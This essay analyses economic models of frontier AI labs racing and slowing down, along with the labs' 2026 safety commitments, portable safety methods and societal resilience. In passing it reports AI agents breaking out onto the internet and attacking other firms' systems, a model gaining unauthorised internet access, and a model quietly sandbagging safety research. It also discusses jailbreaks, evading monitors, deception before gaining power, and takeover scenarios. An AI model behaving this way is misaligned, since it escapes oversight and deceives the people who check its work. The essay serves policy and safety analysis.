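In the middle range, each firm will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same and race if it expects a race, although both would prefer to slow down together. A public statement of intent could therefore matter even if nobody can enforce it. Trying to slow down may also cost little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then goes back to racing because the rival never slows. The attempt costs the firm about 1.5 percent of its expected profits.

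Two firms that are already far above the threshold may keep racing even when pacing from the start would have been better for both. To get back to safety, they have to stop and wait for safety work to catch up. Meanwhile, their profits stop growing and their existing systems remain dangerous. With a hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms in the example would wait only if this took less than about 2.6 years.

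The firms' joint interest can also conflict with safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two dividing lines in the example fall from 2 and 5 percent to 0.8 and 2 percent. It also makes racing less dangerous, since the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but under the conditions that Fudenberg and Koh assume, the first effect matters more. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms still race at some levels of danger, even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

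A higher hazard favours pacing because the firms have more to avoid. Measures that make racing safer without removing the hazard could therefore lead the firms to race when they would otherwise have paced.

A firm's patience affects whether it paces or races if the hazard grows as the race goes on, but not if the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each year of racing. A firm that discounts profits at 10 percent a year would treat this like a steady hazard of about 2.1 percent, which is just enough to sustain pacing. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the same rising hazard would be like a steady one of 1.1 percent, and the firms would race. A company that needs quick profits to satisfy its investors may behave like the less patient firm.

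All of this assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, but no developer knows this for real AI systems. If one company believes safety research supports a faster pace than its rival believes, it may think it is keeping to a safe pace while the rival sees a race and speeds up too.

### Hidden models

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only old progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between a model's development and its deployment, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm that breaks away then gets a head start as long as the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the rival cannot catch up.

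In the example with a 3 percent hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 4.8 years. With a 2.5 percent hazard, the limit is about 2.2 years, and at exactly 2 percent any lag makes pacing fail. If the hazard is above 5 percent, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. These limits are long because the example's invented growth rates are low. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, including the discount rate, the 4.8-year limit would fall to about six months.

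The paper also assumes that an AI model is profitable and dangerous only after deployment. Real models can be dangerous earlier, as the OpenAI agents were when they broke out onto the internet during testing in July 2026. A rival may therefore learn of a breakaway only after much of the danger has passed or the disaster has happened, so the lag probably does more harm than the paper's model implies.

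Outside inspectors could shorten the delay before rivals learn that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an evaluation group such as METR follow their research from the inside. Inspectors would have to report quickly and in enough detail for rivals to tell whether the company was still going slowly, so checking a model's safety before its release would not be enough.

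### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing new systems, so it ends when the last firm stops. Both firms then go on earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where, for a firm level with its rival, the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Before that point, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the one that continues gains a lead.

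In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. The ceiling is where

hazard = b + c/2

Here *b* is how fast a firm's own progress enlarges the prize, and *c* is how strongly market share depends on being ahead. The contest term is halved because a firm level with its rival already has half the market. With *b* = 0.3, *c* = 1, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the ceiling comes after 3.5 units of time. Without the contest for market share, it would come after 1.0.

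When firms compete for market share, the chance that a disaster happens before they stop rises from 22 percent to as much as 78 percent. So even if the race has a limit, that limit can be far too high to protect anyone.

The ceiling also depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival stops. If they notice too slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until there is a disaster. If they notice sooner, they do stop eventually, but each may wait to confirm that the other has stopped first.

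Whether developers slow down also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would stop now if their rival did, but suspect that the rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, slightly faster news can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop, which tempts both to wait.

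A firm risks less by slowing down first if it can speed up again when its rivals don't follow. Its ability to resume also gives those rivals a reason to cooperate.

### What rivals should know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams decide only once, and learning each other's strength can lead them to take more risk. A team can use what it knows about a rival to work out how much safety to give up, and the rival cannot respond. This is compatible with the result here, that restraint depends on firms seeing each other's progress, because these firms decide repeatedly. Each can respond to what it sees, and the prospect of that response makes a breakaway less profitable.

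The same disclosure could alarm a competitor or reassure it. Suppose a company reveals that its secret model is nearly as good as the leader's. The leader may be alarmed and cut its testing, as in the one-decision model. But if the two are already pacing, regular reports would reassure each that the other is not about to pull ahead. Disclosure is therefore safest when the companies share some expectation about speed and when it begins before they suspect each other of racing.

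### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and still come first. For example, after finishing a model, it could spend the spare months tracing the causes of bad behaviour or strengthening its safeguards, or it could move chips from capability research to safety research. If the first system decides the outcome, this work can directly lower the risk. If later systems are just as dangerous, the leader has only postponed the danger unless its rivals also slow down when they catch up.

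The leader must also know how long its lead is. OpenAI and Anthropic were too close in late 2026 for either to count on months to spare. Together they had a longer lead, since Chinese models were further behind. But to use it to slow down, each had to trust the other not to pull ahead.

Gan calculated what happens in the three-developer model if one developer holds back and the other two adjust. The table shows those results and the restrained developer's chance of winning the commercial prize, which follows from Gan's formula for the contest.

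| Restrained developer's computing power for capability research | Its chance of the prize | Rivals' share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit bound all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one developer gives up almost all chance of winning and achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own restraint, because the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent if its rivals had not reacted.

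The rivals slow down a little because their chances of winning rise to about half, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. But the contest between them is also closer to even, so a small gain in speed is worth more. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving developer keeps, the second effect could outweigh the first, and the rivals would speed up.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that developers can sustain a slowdown. The results differ mainly because developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to their rivals, while those in Gan's fix their speeds in advance and so cannot punish a breach. The models also differ on whether it helps when developers behind the leader slow down. It does in Gan's model, where each developer causes a third of the danger,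 but in Fudenberg and Koh's only the leader's restraint helps.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic called in June for a coordinated way to pause, but OpenAI slowed down first. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Axios reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

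Amodei's essay of September 12 went further than these steps by proposing a slower pace for the whole industry. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents' attacks in July made Amodei fear that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

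The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company's conduct easier to check but does not slow the company down.

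Amodei also explained why a slowdown made sense in 2026 when it had not in 2023. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but a company could also use it each time to put off slowing down until the next, more informative model.

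Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea, but none of them announced a slowdown in these replies. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which Berkowitz describes as a major customer of Musk's data centres.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, he wrote, and could simply "agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended in return, "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability would discipline them better than a system of government approvals. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

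Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the idea that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. But this restraint works only if the hazard to the firms is high enough, their progress is visible and each expects the other to hold back. Talking to each other would help firms meet the last two conditions, but antitrust law may get in the way. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The model also includes only two firms, and a capable third that refused to slow down could undo their restraint.

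Other critics suspected that the proposal served Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and doubts that the industry should police itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's plan would let companies slow down without giving up their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, pacing begins with the leader letting its rival catch up. A company that accepted this would give its rivals much better evidence of its sincerity than one that asked every company to keep its current position in the race.

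Eight days after the essay, on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training no longer has live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause did interrupt frontier work, but a containment failure forced it, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. At the usual rate, Epoch AI's index rises by less than half a point in eleven days.

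The best later evidence of voluntary slowing is Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company did this mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

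By Gan's rough, illustrative numbers, if such a delay pushed back one developer's whole takeoff period by six weeks, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, and the developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. This assumes that safety research continues during the delay and the stock of chips stays the same. If all three developers did the same, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 71 percent.

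Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better capabilities. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would add up to eight weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

The record scores of November 2026 show that publicly visible progress had not slowed by then. This is weak evidence that the companies were insincere, because delaying a future model's early training would have a visible effect only months later.

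Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needs to be in front, since Amodei accepts that a company that isn't leading can still draw its rivals into a race to the top, though less powerfully. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

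Companies have written their safety rules to account for careless rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which could change this clause.

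Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, warned that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and it made Google's own adoption partly dependent on what others did. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was creating serious risk without equivalent safeguards, but required it to acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to act if it did so.

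Such clauses resemble the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back only as long as the other does. But a firm that responds by racing takes profits from the rival that broke away, while one that lowers its safeguards mainly adds to the danger for everyone. In the earlier example, one careless developer with a 20 percent risk and four careful ones with 1 percent each gave a total risk of about 23 percent. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 10 percent, the total rises to 30 percent. If all four do so, the total rises to 48 percent, although each still has only half the careless developer's risk.

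When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it kept a narrower commitment. According to Time, the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That puts the duty to slow down on the company with the most room to do so. But when two companies are nearly level and each suspects the other of secretly having a better model, perhaps neither will ever conclude that it is ahead.

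## Measures that protect people whichever developer leads

A promise that binds only the leader does little good if no company thinks it is leading. Other measures would lower the danger from every developer, whether or not anyone knows who is ahead. Suppose a new safety method halves the risks from the invented developers A, B and C, which were 5, 20 and 40 percent. If the first developer to build advanced AI decides the outcome, the overall risk falls from 16.5 to 8.3 percent. If any developer can endanger everyone, it falls from 54.4 to 29.8 percent. The method is worth having whatever each developer's chance of winning.

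Such measures include safety methods that any developer can adopt and protections outside the laboratories, such as better cyber defence, that limit the harm a dangerous system can do. Both are examples of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters most. If defenders get an AI tool that finds and fixes software flaws a year before attackers get one that exploits them, people are safer, even if both tools arrive sooner than they otherwise would.

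The same tool can often be used for both attack and defense, so who gets it first determines which side is ahead. Anthropic gave its Mythos model first to people who defend computer systems, which put them ahead for a while without a separate defensive technology.

### When a developer will pay for safety

Accepting a safety tax lowers a developer's chance of winning the race. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and each has an 80 percent chance of building a safe system. One of them could adopt a method that raises its chance of building a safe system to 90 percent. The table shows how much of its 50 percent chance of winning it should be willing to give up for that method, depending on how it sees the race.

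| The developer's view | Largest loss it should accept |
| --- | --- |
| It values a rival's safe success at 90% of its own | 28 points |
| It values a rival's safe success at half its own | 10 points |
| It puts no value on a rival's success | 5.6 points |
| It puts no value on a rival's success and thinks the method would only raise its safety from 98% to 99% | 0.5 points |

If the method's safety tax is eight points, only the developers in the first two rows will adopt it. If researchers cut the tax to three points, the developer in the third row will adopt it too. The overconfident developer in the last row will refuse until the tax is almost zero. A lower safety tax mainly changes what the more competitive developers do, because those who mind least about losing would have adopted the method at the higher tax anyway.

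### What makes a method portable

A safety method is portable if it is cheap, works on models other than its inventors' own, and is published in enough detail for others to copy. Filters that check a model's answers before users see them nearly meet these conditions. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities, such monitoring tools are simple to add and nearly all frontier systems have them, though some developers apply them more rigorously than others. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily switch such a filter off.

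A more durable method is to remove dangerous material before training. In an experiment cited by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models given other protections after training. Any developer could use this method, and the protection remains when the model's parameters become public. However, it doesn't protect models that already exist, and researchers don't yet know which other dangerous abilities it would prevent.

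"Unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, would be more convenient but is much weaker. The best current versions withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. They also remove some useful knowledge, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that some developers release models without safeguards to preserve quality.

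Developers who refuse a method matter most if they are the most dangerous ones. In the example, if A and B halve their risks but C does not, the chance that at least one of the three causes a catastrophe falls only from 54 to 47 percent. If C adopts the method too, the chance falls to 30 percent.

Companies may also keep a good safety method secret because it reveals how their models work, or never hear about a rival's. Regular contact would help them learn about each other's methods. On September 29, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could spread methods among the signatories, but no Chinese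 developer signed.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments and chip suppliers can influence safety through the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. For each developer,

safety odds = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

The safety odds are the chance of avoiding a disaster divided by the chance of causing one. *A* measures how productive safety work is. α measures how much safety improves with extra computing power, and β measures the same for performance. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises.

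Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer's safety odds are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Computing power becomes cheaper, and the developer doubles what it spends on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 83 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to 74 percent, because the added performance increases the risk by more than the added safety spending reduces it. The effect changes direction where θ equals α/β, which is 1 here. For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes AI safer only if θ is above that threshold. A portable method that lowers θ could therefore make cheap computing power improve safety instead of reducing it. The paper does not estimate θ for real systems.

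A subsidy for a single developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. This assumes the reward for winning is fixed. If the developer also wants a more capable system for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on performance.

A smaller subsidy can backfire by making the other developers cut corners to keep up. Which developer to subsidise also depends on why one is more careful than its rival. If the careful developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better. But if it is careful because it fears a disaster more, subsidising the rival is often better, because the rival feels less pressure to cut corners once it is ahead and the careful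 developer won't cut many when it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computing the outcome for many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions they did not test.

Subsidising one developer also means choosing a winner, which portable methods are meant to avoid. Offering every developer discounted computing power for safety research would avoid this, but the same chips can also be used for capability research. A company could move its existing safety work to the discounted chips and use the chips this frees up to build stronger models. The paper suggests studying contracts that give a developer cheap computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

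### Why better safety methods can speed up the race

In Gan's model of three racing developers, each slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the danger enough. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger left to remove, the developers gain less from a month of delay, so they speed up and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

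| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | Computing power for capability research after developers react | Takeoff period | Risk after developers react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 17 months | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 16 months | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 15 months | 44% |

This rebound cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, so better methods still make AI much safer in the model, but they don't replace a limit on speed. Even if safety research is twice as productive, the race carries a 44 percent risk, while a common limit on speed lowers the risk to 6 percent with today's methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a similar rebound if all three developers must devote more of their computing power to safety.

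The rebound depends on the assumptions of Gan's model. Developers in it also speed up when safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, because a month of delay then yields too little knowledge to justify waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to hold back, because it raises the threshold below which they face no danger. Gan's model has no such threshold, and each developer weighs a little more danger against a better chance of winning the prize.

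Some safety research could also speed up the race more directly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that methods for supervising very capable AI could help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. Without such methods, a developer might hold those systems back.

### Publishing capability findings

Publishing safety methods helps careless developers catch up on safety. Gan also considers a case where all three developers immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. They would then be building on the same knowledge and would reach advanced AI at the same time, so none could improve its chance of winning by going faster.

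Publication would also make each developer take into account the full danger of its research. When findings are private, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. When findings are public, its research still adds a third of the danger but brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much. Each developer then faces the same trade-off as under a common rule and voluntarily chooses the same speed. The share of computing power devoted to capability research falls from 50 to 0.06 percent.

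In practice, publication would fall short of this. If a developer publishes its findings three months late, it could keep a three-month head start, which in Gan's model raises its chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals from 33 to 39 percent. Keeping findings secret would give developers a reason to race again in the same way. A foreign developer could read all the others' findings without publishing its own, and would then know more than any of them.

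Partial openness could be worse than either full openness or secrecy. Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* warns that sharing source code and scientific results, and possibly information about capabilities, could bring competitors closer together. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If publication cut that lead to 0.1 without removing the prize for winning, the risk would rise to 90 percent.

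Publication also makes misuse easier. Gan's model leaves this out because it considers only the danger from systems that pursue the wrong goals. A finding that makes every developer's model better at designing drugs may also help someone make a poison. The problem is clearest with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, although they also let outside researchers study AI and keep a few companies from controlling all of it.

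Bostrom's paper was more favourable to openness about safety measures and about developers' goals. Publishing a safety method lowers the safety tax for everyone and doesn't give rivals a stronger model, unless the method also improves performance. Developers still have a reason to withhold some details, since a full description of a monitoring system would help people evade it.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

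In Gan's model, AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period, but a month of safety research adds as much knowledge at the end as at the beginning. If AI helped equally with both, the danger would be much lower.

AI can already do some safety work that has a clear test of success, such as searching for inputs that get past a model's safeguards, but other safety work is harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Developers can often measure a gain in capability with a test score, but safety researchers have to ask whether a system with a good score is safe or has only learned to pass the test.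 AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, developers used their internal models in 2026 to automate safety evaluations and oversight, which made it harder for them to know how well their oversight worked. Nobody had verified that the supervising models were aligned. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A company that gives AI most of its safety research therefore needs people, or systems it has better reason to trust, to check the results.

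### Protection outside the laboratories

Safety methods will sometimes fail even if every developer uses them. In one competition described by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Developers have made such attacks take much more work, but they haven't stopped them. Societal resilience is a society's ability to limit the harm when something goes wrong and to recover from it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that the danger of an AI system depends on both what it can do and how well prepared a country is, so the same model could cause a disaster in one country and a brief disruption in another.

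Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because the model often has too little context to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft regardless of which AI system or person wrote the message.

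*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes between measures that avoid a harmful use, measures that defend against it and measures that remedy the damage. With an engineered disease, for example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous orders, health services can detect an outbreak early, and hospitals can treat the people who fall ill. These measures also help against natural diseases, so they would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

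In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. *AI Preparedness*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is less optimistic. It argues that defenders have been slower to adopt AI because they must follow rules on procurement, data protection and liability, which attackers can ignore. The attacks that GLM 5.3 built from published Firefox fixes support this view by showing that finding flaws first is not enough if fixes are slow to reach users. CFG also warns that an AI system that protects a network is itself a valuable target.

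Backup systems matter most in power, water and transport. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they are still struggling with. AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. If a power company needs AI to restart the grid, and the AI needs power from the grid, a blackout could be very hard to end. A control system that works without AI would solve this, but only if the company keeps staff who know how to use it. Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces workers, and argue that building in safeguards now will be much cheaper than adding them later.

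When an AI agent causes harm, someone has to find out where it is running and who can stop it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends research on identity markers for agents and on ways to monitor the companies that supply their computing power. It concedes that determined attackers can get around most such monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor propose early warning systems, a duty to report incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help people respond to an incident before it spreads.

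### Testing policies against several futures

Governments must choose among these measures without knowing how AI will develop. If they had reliable probabilities for each possible future, they could choose the policies that do best on average. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that no such probabilities exist for AI risk, since experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It recommends policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong.

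The Centre for Future Generations tried to find policies that would protect Europe whichever developer leads. In *The future of AI*, it sets out five trajectories, which differ mainly in whether AI comes to automate its own research and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. It then considered what Europe would need to protect in each.

| Trajectory | What happens | Main concern for Europe's defences |
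| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Progress slows and capable AI spreads widely | Widespread phishing and manipulation |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Pressure from companies that control access to AI |
| Arms Race | The United States and China put speed before safety | A higher chance of AI-enabled attacks |
| Diplomacy | An incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate | Secure infrastructure for checking agreements |
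| Takeoff | AI automates its own research | The security of models and training centres |

The researchers began with more than 40 policies. Evaluators judged how urgent each one was, how hard it would be to carry out, how much political support it could win and how well it would work in each trajectory. They also chose their ten favourites. The final list has 20 options, including AI-powered cyber defence, research on safeguards that are harder to bypass, and higher pay to attract AI experts into government. CFG rates higher pay as useful in all five trajectories, though less so in Plateau.

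This kind of test can expose a policy that works in only one future. But the ratings are the evaluators' opinions, and a policy that does well in five imagined futures may fail in a sixth. The evaluators also asked what would strengthen Europe's position, which isn't always what would make AI safer. Two of the options, special zones for AI data centres and a European institution that would train its own advanced models, could make Europe less dependent on foreign companies, but in most race models another well-funded competitor adds to the danger.

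The report also warns against choosing only some of the options, because they depend on one another: "Partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results." If so, the plan as a whole is less robust than its parts. If each of the 20 options independently had a 90 percent chance of being carried out, the chance of carrying out all of them would be only 12 percent. Cyber defence and disease detection are more robust, since each would help even if governments did nothing else.

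### Systems that escape human control

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want it to become central, with alignment as only one of many protections. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling who has AI, or aligning every model, will be enough. They also think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. If they are right, there will be time to strengthen defences as problems appear.

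The main objection to these defences is that they may not withstand an AI system that escapes human control. Societies have learned to handle hackers and epidemics through repeated experience, but a system much more capable than its opponents could strike many targets at once, adapt to each defence and leave people no chance to learn from their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against misuse would also work against misaligned AI. They consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative, because organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. A system could earn those responsibilities by behaving well until it has power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it. Their argument also assumes that a system has only the access people give it, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents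 broke into other companies' systems.

How much this objection matters depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose outside defences stop 80 percent of the catastrophes that would begin with misuse or accidents, but only 10 percent of those in which a system escapes control. If each kind makes up half the risk from A, B and C, and any of the three can endanger everyone, the overall risk falls from 54 to 32 percent. If nine tenths of the risk comes from loss of control, the overall risk falls only to 47 percent.

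Defences that cannot stop such a system may still slow it down. In the earlier example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system needs 30 days to attack and its rivals need 10 days to defend themselves. The system must therefore be more than 20 days ahead to end up as the only power. If stronger defences doubled the attack time to 60 days, the system would need a lead of more than 50 days. This would make a takeover harder for a company as well as a misaligned system, as long as the defenders' own AI did not share the flaw that made the attacker dangerous.

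Some forms of resilience could increase the danger from loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open-weight models because these prevent a few companies from holding all the power and give defenders good tools. They concede that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is harder with open-weight models than with early warning systems or disease detection, because a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

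## Making first place worth less, or reducing the number of competitors

Outside defences don't change developers' reasons to race. Other proposals would weaken those reasons, either by limiting what a developer loses by coming second or by reducing the number of competitors.

Suppose two equally strong developers compete for a prize of 100, which nobody gets if there is a catastrophe. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner's system is 90 percent likely to be safe. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, but its system is only 80 percent likely to be safe.

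| What happens to the prize | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner gets 100, loser gets 0 | 45 | 48 |
| Winner gets 70, loser gets 30 | 45 | 44.4 |
| Winner gets 70, charity gets 30 | 31.5 | 33.6 |

In the second row, the developer does better by being careful, because it also profits if its rival wins safely. Being careful is the better choice once the loser's share is above 25. In the last row, the winner gives up just as much as in the second, but the developer still cuts corners because losing is still worth nothing.

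### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, models two rivals that can each launch AGI. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *q*, and launching it costs *I*. A catastrophe costs each rival *D*, whoever causes it. The second rival gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

first = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

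second = SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a rival compares them. Being first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 10, *q* is 80 percent, *D* is 200 and the loser gets nothing. Being first is better than being second if the system is worth more than 12.5, but a launch has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the system is worth 50, for example, launching it has an expected value of −10, but letting the rival launch has an expected value of −40.

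If *D* rises to 300, the upper limit rises to 87.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't stop the rivals from racing, and it widens the range in which they race at an expected loss.

Distrust makes this worse. If a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 77 percent, the value at which it would launch falls from 12.5 to 5. A larger *D* lowers that value further, so the developer most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to launch. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified racing by claiming to be safer than their rivals.

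### What liability and prize sharing change

A penalty that falls only on the developer that launches raises the launch value because it does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 100 for an unsafe system raises the launch value from 12.5 to 37.5. A liability of 400, twice *D*, raises it to 112.5, the point at which a launch becomes worthwhile for the two rivals together. The liability has to be twice *D* because the developer's own loss still cancels out, so the penalty must equal both rivals' losses combined.

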